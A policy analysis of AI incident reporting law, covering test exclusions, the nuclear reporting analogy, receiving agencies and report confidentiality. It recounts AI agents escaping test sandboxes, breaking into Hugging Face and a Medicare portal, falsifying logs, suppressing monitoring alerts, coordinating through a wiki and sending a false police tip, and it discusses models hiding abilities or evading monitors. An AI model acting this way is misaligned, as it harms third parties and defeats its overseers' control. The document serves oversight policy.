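Defenders of narrow triggers ask for precision. The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions with concrete thresholds, so that every company applies them the same way, and warns against deadlines that assume the company has already found the root cause. Both requests are sensible, but the state laws' deception trigger satisfies neither. A wide trigger can be more precise than a narrow one. An on-call engineer can quickly establish that an agent has logged in to a server the company does not own, but could argue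 for weeks about whether the login "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena would let any of these trigger a report: deception, loss of control, unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or failures of safety or security. "Unexpected" would need a definition too, or developers would disagree about what they had expected.

### Rewards for hiding misbehaviour

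Excluding tests gives developers a reason to describe their work as testing. Suppose a company's coding agents work on its real software all year while staff score the results. The company could call this an evaluation and argue that a broad exclusion covers anything the agents do.

Removing the exclusion would instead tempt developers to monitor less, for example by keeping fewer logs or setting their monitors to flag fewer events. They might do so even if nobody fined them for incidents, to avoid looking more dangerous than a careless rival. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with voluntary disclosure, where companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that do not cooperate.

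A similar problem could affect the models themselves. Suppose a developer must report every escape from its test environment, and it trains the next version on the escapes it caught. If the number of reports then falls, the new version may have stopped trying to escape, or it may now try only in ways the monitors miss. The number of reports does not show which. The agents METR studied had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, so the second possibility should be taken seriously.

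Excluding tests would not solve this problem, because developers want models that pass their tests and will train against the failures they see whether or not they have to report them. A reporting duty would add to the pressure mainly if officials or journalists treated a low number of reports as evidence of safety. It would be more useful for developers to report how they corrected the behaviour and whether the correction still worked in tests they had not used for training.

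Two recommendations in GovAI's brief would help with the companies' incentives. The first is to try out safe harbours, which give a company a reason to come forward by protecting it from certain consequences if it reports early and candidly. The second is to specify what data developers must preserve, so that an investigator can use the logs to find out what a company left out.

### The nuclear rule

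American nuclear plants operate under a narrow testing exclusion that avoids several of these problems. *Licensee event report system*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that dates from 1983, requires a plant's operator to send a report whenever one of nine listed types of safety system "actuates", or comes into operation, automatically or by hand. These include the system that rapidly shuts down the reactor. The rule exempts actuations that were part of a "pre-planned sequence during testing or reactor operation", and certain actuations caused by a false signal. A parallel set of nuclear rules in the eCFR has the same exception for planned tests.

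The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reads "pre-planned" strictly. A procedure or similar document must show that staff actually expect the specific actuation to occur. The NRC's guidance works through several examples:

- Operators shut down a reactor using a procedure that calls for a manual scram at low power. They do not have to report it. If something goes wrong during the shutdown and forces an unplanned scram, they do.
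- A technician calibrating equipment accidentally causes a short circuit, and an emergency generator starts. The operator must report this, because that step of the procedure did not say the generator would start.
- Two pumps stop, and staff scram the reactor because their written instructions for that failure tell them to. One plant withdrew its notification of such an event, but the NRC decided that it was reportable. The plant had planned how to respond to the failure, but it had not planned the failure.
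- Maintenance staff know that a temporary electrical connection may slip and set off several safety systems. They write down the risk and brief the control room, and then the connection slips. The operator must still report it, because nobody definitely expected it to happen.

The nuclear example is stricter than the FAA's exception for rocket tests. The FAA lets a company exempt a failure by naming it beforehand as a possibility, but a nuclear operator cannot exempt a risk by listing it.

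The rule also discourages operators from ignoring old records. Operators must normally report any event they discover within three years of its occurrence, and they have 60 days from discovery to do so. The report must give the causes, how staff discovered each failure, the planned corrections and any similar events the operator knows of at the same plant. Many actuations also require notification within four or eight hours.

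The AI equivalent of a safety system would be a real safeguard, such as the barrier around a test environment, a monitor that can stop an agent, or an emergency shutdown. A developer would report when a model got past one of these or forced staff to use one, unless the developer had predicted this in the test plan. In the ExploitGym test, OpenAI expected its agents to attack practice targets, so it would not have had to report those attacks. It would have had to report the agents' takeover of an internal software service, which it did not expect. Its responders discovered the takeover on 5 July, so with an eight-hour deadline a public authority would have known about it almost a week before the attack on Hugging Face began.

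Developers would not have to decide whether a model had deceived anyone. A tester who gave a model a fake log to falsify would not have to file a report, because the model would not have bypassed a real safeguard. But the rule would be harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Nuclear regulators have a settled list of safety systems, whereas safeguards vary between AI developers and change often. A monitor might also block thousands of harmless commands in a day.

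The NRC requires reports only when enough of a system operates to perform its safety function, so a worker who closes one wrong valve during a test does not trigger a report. An AI rule could similarly exclude a single blocked command and cover only cases in which a model gets through a safeguard or staff have to stop the run.

### Other places to draw the line

Lawmakers could base the exclusion on something other than the test's purpose. They could require a report if the developer had not named the behaviour in advance, if effects left the test environment, if the owner of an affected system had not agreed to the test, or if the behaviour indicates what the model would do in deployment. Alternatively, they could require prompt reports of escapes from the test environment and periodic summaries of everything else.

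The table applies each option to the same cases. "Yes" means that the developer would have to report the event. The table assumes that developers had named only what they planned to test, and it treats the posts on the German wiki as if they had come from a test. For one of the other cases, KQED reported that a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model in April to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet.

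| Case | Not named in advance | Left the test environment | Owner had not agreed | Indicates behaviour in deployment | Two-speed duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model falsifies a fake log in a deception test | No | No | No | Perhaps | Summary |
| Model finds a dangerous series of flaws on a practice network, as planned | No | No | No | Yes | Summary |
| Mythos breaks out on request, then reaches the wider internet | Only the second step | Yes | Unclear | Perhaps | Prompt for the second step |
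| OpenAI's agents take over an internal software service | Yes | Depends on the boundary | No | Perhaps | Prompt |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Prompt |
| Google's Gemini, in the contractor Irregular's exercise, enters three companies that it mistakes for its target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Prompt |
| OpenAI's agents fill a dormant wiki with posts | Yes | Yes | Depends on the wiki's rules | Perhaps | Prompt |
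| Anthropic's model sends the police a false tip | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Perhaps | Prompt |

Excluding only results **named in advance** catches every escape in the table, but it misses dangerous results that the developer expected. It also encourages developers to write long lists of possible failures. The nuclear standard would prevent that by excluding only events that staff actually expected. But developers often run tests because they do not know what a model will do, so that standard would make many ordinary results reportable unless the law also limited reporting to cases where the model got past a real safeguard.

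The reporting duty could cover only tests in which the model has effects outside the test environment. An outside connection is usually easier to prove than deception, but this rule would still cover some trivial events, such as an agent downloading a public manual from a website it was not supposed to visit. It would also cover the message that the researcher asked Mythos to send. It would miss a model that deceived its evaluators without leaving its sandbox. Because some tests allow internet access, the developer would have to record beforehand which sites and services the model could use.

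OpenAI's own proposal comes closest to drawing the line at the owner's consent, which resembles CIRCIA's exclusion for tests that the owner requested. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a statement by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for prompt written notice to affected parties when a model in development or evaluation gets around another organisation's security controls without authorisation. To trigger notice, the model must also "materially access, alter, or destroy" protected systems or confidential information.

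This would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It would probably not have covered the false police tip or Anthropic's visa applications, because the models used channels open to anyone. It would also have left out the takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which was the best warning of what followed. The notice would go to the victim, who might have no reason to pass it on to a government. Lehane separately supports federal reports of other serious incidents, but in September OpenAI was still working out which ones. Even so, one of the largest developers was asking for a duty that applies during tests, which is hard to reconcile with exempting tests altogether.

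**Behaviour in deployment** is the only one of the first four lines that clearly covers the planned test on a practice network, where the model did nothing wrong but showed a dangerous ability. It is also the hardest to apply, as the column of "perhaps" suggests. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the ExploitGym test, so it could have argued that the customer version would behave differently. Checking that claim would have required more tests.

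In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a more disciplined way to connect tests with deployment. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" giving its reasons for believing the model is safe enough and the evidence for each. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws. If a new test showed that it could, the developer would have to report the result even though nobody had been harmed.

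This would pick out the test results that change an earlier judgement about safety. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, though the paper notes that developers could in principle write similar documents for internal use. A model in early testing may not have a safety case that an incident could weaken. Developers would also have a reason to write vague claims, because vague claims are harder to produce evidence against.

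### Prompt reports for escapes, summaries for the rest

With two reporting schedules, the law would not need a single threshold for which test results to report. A developer would send a short notice within, say, 72 hours if a model did something uninstructed outside its test environment or disabled a real safeguard. The notice would state what happened, which systems the model reached, whether it was still active and whether the developer had told the owners of those systems. A fuller report would follow once the developer had dealt with the emergency. Other test results would go into a quarterly summary, which would give the number and type of tests, how often models misbehaved, and anything the developer had not seen before.

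Arnold and Llerena support most parts of this scheme. They favour a simple notice followed by a thorough report when fast reporting would hinder the response, and they cite METR's view that periodic reporting saves time and avoids rushed assessments before a release. However, they would set looser deadlines and think events like the Hugging Face break-in may not need a fast report. The Medicare breach is a good argument for at least a fast notice, because the portal's owner learned of the breach only from OpenAI, which had by then known for about a month.

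The developer would also have to decide how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem because it is unclear when one incident ends and whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face over several days, and a separate notice for each would have been useless. A two-speed law could allow one notice for a group of related events, with updates if the agents reached a new victim.

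The summaries are the riskier half of the scheme because a quarterly table of AI test results could hide a warning, much as the FDA's bulk reporting hid how often surgical staplers failed. For instance, a model that deliberately failed a safety test to hide a dangerous ability would not have left its test environment, so the result might go unreported for three months and then appear only as one of 40 cases of "deception". The law could reduce this risk by borrowing from Ortega and requiring a prompt report of any result that contradicts what the developer has told the government about a model. Even then, the summaries would be useful only if their recipients knew enough about AI to notice an important change and had the authority to ask the developer about it.

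## Which bodies should receive the reports

An incident report does little good if the people who receive it can't understand it, check it or act on it. Six qualities matter in a receiving body:

- technical skill, so that its staff can tell a serious escape from a routine test failure
- power to demand records from a developer and, in the worst case, to stop a model
- the ability to keep secrets, since a report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed
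- independence from AI companies and from officials whose job is to promote AI
- legal permanence, so that a new administration cannot close it on its first day
- the ability to warn those at risk, including people in other countries.

Some of these six qualities conflict. Developers will be less candid with an agency that can fine them, and an agency that is good at keeping secrets may be slow to warn outsiders. No existing or proposed recipient has all six, so there is a good case for dividing the work among several bodies, as American aviation does.

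### State offices

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and cyberattacks. It can take a call at any hour and knows how to reach police forces, hospitals and utilities. Its AI expertise is more recent. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the November report by Ziosi and colleagues on carrying out SB 53, has since joined the office. The report lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. An office with few AI specialists would struggle with that sorting.

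SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no power to demand logs, question engineers or pause a test. A developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a developer for a fine.

The section also allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. In doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The permitted recipients do not include the victim, other developers or foreign governments. The section does not forbid a general warning, but officials would have no clear authority to send the report to a company that an AI agent had just broken into.

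New York's law sets up an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department is used to examining companies in confidence, and since 2017 it has required financial firms to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, but it will have to build up its knowledge of AI. Illinois will open a third reporting channel on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their offices may each have to judge the same event and could reach different conclusions. They could also compete for the same few specialists.

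### Federal agencies and the White House

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff are better able than most officials to read a transcript of an agent's actions and judge what went wrong. But the centre cannot compel developers to hand over transcripts, and it belongs to a department whose main job is to help American business.

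The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the same department. The Under Secretary could require more information in each report than California does, but only by regulation. The Under Secretary would also receive the licensed outside organisations' assessments of the largest developers, and could compare them with the incidents those developers had reported. Developers that failed to report could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation, but the Attorney General would have to bring the case.

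The Under Secretary would be less independent than these powers suggest. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official, and the bill does not mention Senate confirmation. The bill would charge large developers a fee, but only to pay for a register of their names and owners. Congress would have to provide separate money for staff to read incident reports.

A bigger gap is that the bill's reporting section does not require the Under Secretary to alert victims or other developers. The bill also limits access to the reports to staff with a specific need to know. The section's only regular account of incidents is an anonymised summary for Congress and the president, due each year from January 2028.

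CISA is much better at issuing warnings. It publishes alerts about flaws that attackers are using and works with similar agencies abroad. But it lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and some AI incidents, such as the false police tip, are outside its field.

The NSA has great technical skill and keeps secrets well, but it also collects foreign intelligence. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it for spying, so a developer that reported a flaw to the NSA could not be sure the software's maker would hear of it promptly. The agency would be more useful advising another recipient than receiving the reports first.

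The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Emil Michael, who joined the administration as the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, runs the reporting process. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

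The one real advantage of a White House channel is speed. If an AI agent were attacking a power company, a senior official could bring in the FBI, CISA and the Energy Department within an hour. But no statute backs the instruction to disclose, so a developer would not be fined for ignoring it. A later president could also end the arrangement in a day, as happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board. And the Defense Department buys AI from some of the companies that would report, so its officials have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

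### How the EU AI Office handled OpenAI's notice

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and the office's response is the best evidence so far of what a regulator does with an AI incident report. An Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. By 1 August the European Commission was discussing the summer's incidents with both companies, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers the next day.

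On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the duty to report. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as "very cooperative".

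OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Fischer and Presta instead write that OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in fell short. Both accounts could be true if the disclosure was among the documents. In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests about the incidents, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th.

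The questions give a good idea of what the office still lacked. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a Commission spokesperson's list:

- how many incidents there had been
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Even a good notice about one break-in would not answer that question. It is more worrying that, months after the attacks, the regulator was still trying to find out whether any European organisation had been a victim.

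In early December this was still a preliminary inquiry, though several accounts call it an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

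Formal proceedings might concern risk assessment rather than reporting. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers such a failure, because it exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. A case on those grounds could end without settling whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

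The AI Office learned of two other OpenAI incidents in different ways. OpenAI filed an incident report on the German wiki that its agents had filled with messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the agents took over the wiki in the spring and Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

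OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software libraries, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may be quicker than a formal report, but it has no deadline or required contents, and it leaves a weaker record if a dispute follows.

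The AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the existing recipients. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and have a model removed from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete answers to its information requests. No US body that receives AI incident reports has comparable powers over developers.

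It also has more specialists than a state office is likely to hire. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission. Staff of AI companies can use its whistleblower tool, and businesses that build on the models have their own reporting channel. These extra sources matter because, as The Next Web points out, outside researchers discovered the wiki posts before the office or OpenAI's own monitoring did.

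The office is less independent than an investigation board would be. It is part of the Commission, which also wants European companies to adopt AI faster, and the office handles both enforcement and innovation. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell worry instead about dependence on providers, because the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

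The AI Office's record also suggests that it should not handle emergencies. More than four months after OpenAI's public statement, the Office was still weighing whether to open a case. That pace may be reasonable for a regulator preparing for a possible court challenge, but a company whose server an agent had just entered would need a much faster response.

### Investigators, collectors and industry bodies

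An independent investigation board modeled on the NTSB would be a poor first recipient, because most reports would not need a full investigation. It would work better as a second stage, investigating the few incidents with the most serious or puzzling causes. Like the NTSB, it should have subpoena powers and be free to examine the regulator's mistakes.

A neutral body that collects reports but has no enforcement role, like NASA in aviation, would suit near misses and odd test results. However, it could not demand more information, and it would struggle to hide which developer had reported. Reports to this body should supplement compulsory reports of serious incidents, not replace them.

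The Frontier Model Forum could warn other developers quickly, because its members already share information about threats and have staff who understand it. But the companies that would be reporting also run it, and it has no power over them. It also doesn't cover every developer, since xAI signed the White House accord but is not one of its six members. A government could use the Forum to pass on technical warnings while keeping the reports themselves elsewhere.

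The table gives each recipient's legal position and the task that would suit it best.

| Recipient | Basis for receiving AI incident reports | Power over the developer | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | State law | None of its own; the Attorney General can seek fines | Emergencies in California |
| New York and Illinois offices | State laws, from January 2027 | Fines under state law | A check on what the developer tells others |
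| Under Secretary for AI Security | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act | Rules on what reports contain; the Attorney General can seek fines and court orders | Enforcement |
| Commerce's AI centre | Voluntary | None | Technical analysis |
| CISA | Voluntary until CIRCIA's rule takes effect | Subpoenas under CIRCIA, for covered organisations | Warning victims |
| NSA | Voluntary | None | Advice on attacks |
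| Super Intelligence Force | White House instruction, without a statute | None of its own | Coordinating agencies in a crisis |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Can demand information, fine, and remove a model from the market | Enforcement |
| Investigation board | Proposed | Subpoenas, if lawmakers grant them | Causes of the worst incidents |
| Neutral collector | Proposed | None | Near misses |
| Frontier Model Forum | Agreement among companies | None | Warning other developers |

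### One desk or several reports

A developer should not have to work out which of these offices to call during an emergency. With a single desk, it would send one notice in one format, and the same specialists would see every incident. They could notice that three companies' agents had escaped through the same product, which three offices with one report each might miss. A single desk would also mean fewer copies of a sensitive document that could be stolen.

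When several offices receive accounts of the same event, a false or incomplete one is easier to spot, as it was after the Cruise crash. Sending reports to several offices also means that an administration that wanted to ignore a report about a favoured company could not stop a state from reading its own copy.

A single office that shares reports automatically would keep most of the benefits of both central reporting and reporting to several authorities. The developer would report once, and the office would have to forward the report within a fixed time to every authority legally entitled to it, as CISA must under CIRCIA. The copies would need different levels of detail, since a state fining a company for late reporting does not need to know how to exploit the flaw.

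The desk should also receive complaints and whistleblower reports, which would help it notice incidents that developers left out and give it more reason to question developers' accounts. SB 53 comes close to this arrangement, because it lets Cal OES and the Attorney General forward employees' reports as well as developers'.

### State or federal receipt

Federal agencies are better placed than states to handle incidents that cross borders because they have foreign counterparts, access to classified information and contacts across every industry. A federal office would therefore be the better main recipient of reports once one existed. But Congress has yet to pass a reporting law, while state laws are already in force or about to take effect, so abolishing the state channels before a federal office exists would be a mistake.

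The FRONTIER Act would preempt the three state laws, but it gives the Under Secretary up to 180 days after enactment to set up the federal reporting channel. If preemption began on the day of enactment, developers might have nowhere to send required reports for up to six months. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal channel opens.

States would lose their own laws, but in return a state attorney general could opt in to receive the same incident reports as the Under Secretary, along with the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. An attorney general who had opted in could also sue a developer that failed to report, normally after notifying the federal Attorney General. While a federal case over the same violation was pending, the state could not bring its own case, and any case it had already brought would pause.

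This would let a state act when the federal government did not, but it has two weaknesses. The opt-in depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue, so an official who disliked it could choose not to issue them. The opt-in also sends the reports to prosecutors. An attorney general is well placed to sue a company that hid an escape, but Cal OES would be better at helping a Californian water company that an agent had attacked. The bill's reporting section does not mention state emergency offices.

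SB 53 offers a gentler way to avoid duplicate reports. Cal OES can designate an equivalent federal law or guidance document, and developers would then file only the federal report. The federal document does not have to require them to send California a copy. If the federal standards later became too weak, Cal OES would have to withdraw the designation, and the state reporting duty would apply again.

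In November 2026, members of Congress proposed keeping stronger state laws in force. Environmental and consumer law often work this way, with a federal rule setting a minimum that states may exceed. But a state's incident reporting law might be stronger in one respect and weaker in another, such as having a shorter deadline but a narrower list of incidents. Congress would need to say whether to compare whole laws or individual duties. Comparing individual duties would preserve more protection, but a developer might then have to combine one law's triggers with another's deadline.

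### Telling the victim and a foreign government

If a developer's model breaks into an organisation's systems, neither SB 53's reporting section nor the FRONTIER Act's requires the developer to tell that organisation. Telling an authority is a poor substitute, since the authority may not be allowed to inform the victim. The developer usually knows which server the model entered, so it should contact the victim directly as soon as it has good reason to believe a break-in happened. The authority should then check that the developer has done so.

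Some early notices will be false alarms, which developers could object to, but checking one takes the victim only a few hours. Stolen passwords may stay in use for weeks if the notice is late. Police may occasionally want a delay, for example to avoid alerting a human attacker. That reason rarely applies when the attacker is the developer's own agent and the developer can switch it off.

The Medicare breach in Australia raises the harder question of whether foreign governments should receive reports. A law that only required a report to OpenAI's home government might not have helped Australia. If California had received the report, SB 53 would have let the state send it to the US federal government, but the law did not list the Australian government among the permitted recipients.

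A federal agency could have alerted Australia sooner. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. If it had told CISA that day, CISA could have called its counterpart, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the same day, 29 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. The Centre is set up to receive such calls, and OpenAI would also have done better to contact it directly than to email an inbox for public tip-offs.

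Relying only on the US government to warn victims would also be risky. US officials might delay a warning for diplomatic reasons, or because they wanted to keep a software flaw available for intelligence work. Some victims will be in countries that have poor relations with the United States. A good rule would therefore require the developer to notify both the victim and the national cyber response team in the victim's country, and require the developer's home government to confirm that both had received the message.

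European law has a partial version of this. According to act legal, Article 55 requires providers to report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act does not define when a national report is appropriate, and the phrase does not cover governments outside the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. According to Uuk, she is raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A shared list of emergency contacts would be a modest first agreement and would have helped in the Australian case.

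### One incident under two designs

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a Californian developer discovers that one of its agents escaped from a chemistry test over the weekend. The agent used a previously unknown flaw in a popular remote-access program to break into the systems of a payroll company in Canada. It falsified its logs to hide this from the developer, and the developer accepts that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is in physical danger, and the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

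If every deadline runs from Monday morning, the laws due to be in force by then require the developer to report to New York and Illinois by Thursday. Its report to the AI Office is due on Saturday, five days after discovery, if the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. Its report to California is due on 16 March. The developer may also phone the payroll company, but none of these reporting rules requires it to.

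Each office then reads a report about an event outside its territory. California may forward its copy to the federal government after considering the risks, and a federal official may then call Canada. If everyone waits for the deadline and California is the first to forward the report, Canada gets the call more than two weeks after the discovery. Other developers that use the same remote-access program in their test environments may hear nothing until its maker publishes a fix.

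Now suppose that Congress has created a single desk at CISA that must pass reports on. The developer has 24 hours to send a short notice, and it must contact the victim and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security itself. It does all three on Monday afternoon. The duty officer phones the Canadian centre to confirm that the message arrived, and makes sure the program's maker knows about the flaw.

On Tuesday, specialists at the Commerce Department's AI centre read the agent's logs at the desk's request and find that the agent reached the internet through a setting that many test environments share. The desk warns other developers about the setting without naming the company or the victim. They can fix it in their own environments that day, even if the maker needs weeks to repair its program.

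The three states and the AI Office receive copies of the notice by Tuesday evening and keep their own powers to ask questions. The developer submits its full account within a month. If the account contradicts the logs, the desk passes the case to the Under Secretary for enforcement, and an investigation board can take up the case if the cause is still unclear.

| Step | Parallel reports in 2027 | One desk with a duty to pass reports on |
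|---|---|---|
| First report to any authority | By Thursday | By Tuesday morning |
| Call to the payroll company | The developer's choice | Required; Monday afternoon |
| Canadian government | Hears if someone chooses to call | Hears on Monday and confirms receipt |
| Maker of the program | Hears if the developer tells it | The desk checks on Monday |
| Other developers | No required warning | Anonymous warning on Tuesday |
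| State offices | New York and Illinois by Thursday; California by 16 March | Copies by Tuesday evening |
| AI Office | By Saturday | Copy by Tuesday evening |

The second design depends heavily on the desk. If its duty officer mistakes the notice for an ordinary software flaw, as Australian staff did with OpenAI's email, the warning to other developers could stall. The direct calls to Canada would still have gone out, and four other authorities would have copies of the notice and could ask why nobody had acted.

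## What stays confidential and what the public learns

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. As Hoefer points out, this information helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor building a case. A competitor might also learn from the report how capable an unreleased model is. Stronger legal protection can make developers more candid, but some kinds also keep the public from learning what happened.

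### Why companies avoid written records of harm

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, hoping companies and governments would add their own records. Eight years later, few have. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames the risk of lawsuits. Someone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and may be able to obtain an internal list of such harms through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result.

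Many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", without describing them as harm. A reporting duty should therefore depend on what happened, not on what the company called it. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make one company's product safer, but other developers would not learn from the mistake.

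The October federal guidance asks for much fuller records. According to Hoefer, it calls on developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. These precautions are sensible, but they produce documents that a plaintiff could request.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community shares, so Bonta did not need to show that the break-in was reportable under SB 53.

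The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap, but the allegation still suggests that voluntary disclosure gave the public a very incomplete picture. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

Bonta also used OpenAI's own publications against it. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions both. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has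 identified, and pointed to its technical reports as evidence of its openness. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is risky.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The order to change practices may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

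### What each protection covers

Lawmakers can protect a report without protecting the company from every consequence of the incident. Immunity, the strongest protection, blocks legal claims over the incident itself. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments could offer in exchange for outside audits and transparency.

| Protection | What it prevents | What remains possible |
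|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public records laws | Outsiders obtaining the report by asking the agency for it | The agency can still use the report against the developer |
| Redaction | Readers seeing selected details, such as an unrepaired flaw | Readers can use everything else |
| Bar on use in court | A plaintiff or prosecutor using the report as evidence | They can prove the same facts in other ways |
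| Bar on use in enforcement | A regulator relying on the report to punish the developer | The regulator can act on evidence from elsewhere |
| Preserved privilege | A developer losing the confidentiality of legal advice by filing a report | Engineers can still be questioned about the facts |
| Full immunity | Claims over the incident, even if the developer was careless | Only claims that the immunity does not cover |

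California offers little beyond the first protection. The section Counsel Stack reproduces exempts incident reports from the state's public records law but does not stop the Attorney General from relying on one in a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act also mainly limits who may read a report. CIRCIA protects companies more because it restricts the use of reports in court and in enforcement.

### How Moran's bill would protect a report

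Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act protects reports about as much as CIRCIA does. The House text exempts them from federal, state and local disclosure laws and preserves legal privilege and trade secret protection. Nobody could use a report, or material the developer created "for the sole purpose" of preparing it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against that developer, or obtain either through discovery in such a case. No government in the United States could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

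The bill has three exceptions. Agencies may use a report to respond to or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department may use it to enforce the reporting duty. The developer also remains liable for the incident if someone can prove liability with information "obtained independently of the report".

Suppose an agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's booking system. An engineer writes in the company's chat that the team had switched off an alarm the week before, and the company later includes this fact in its report to the Commerce Department. The hospital can't obtain the report, but it can sue, request the chat messages and question the engineer under oath. The messages are not protected, because the engineer did not write them for the report. However, the hospital must first find out whose agent caused the damage, and the bill does not require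 anyone to tell it.

It is less clear whether a regulator who read the report could then subpoena the same chat messages. The developer could object that the regulator knew to ask for them only because of the report, and so did not obtain them independently. Courts have dealt with a similar problem when witnesses testify under immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the compelled testimony. If courts read Moran's bill that way, a developer expecting an investigation would have a reason to put as many damaging facts as possible into its report.

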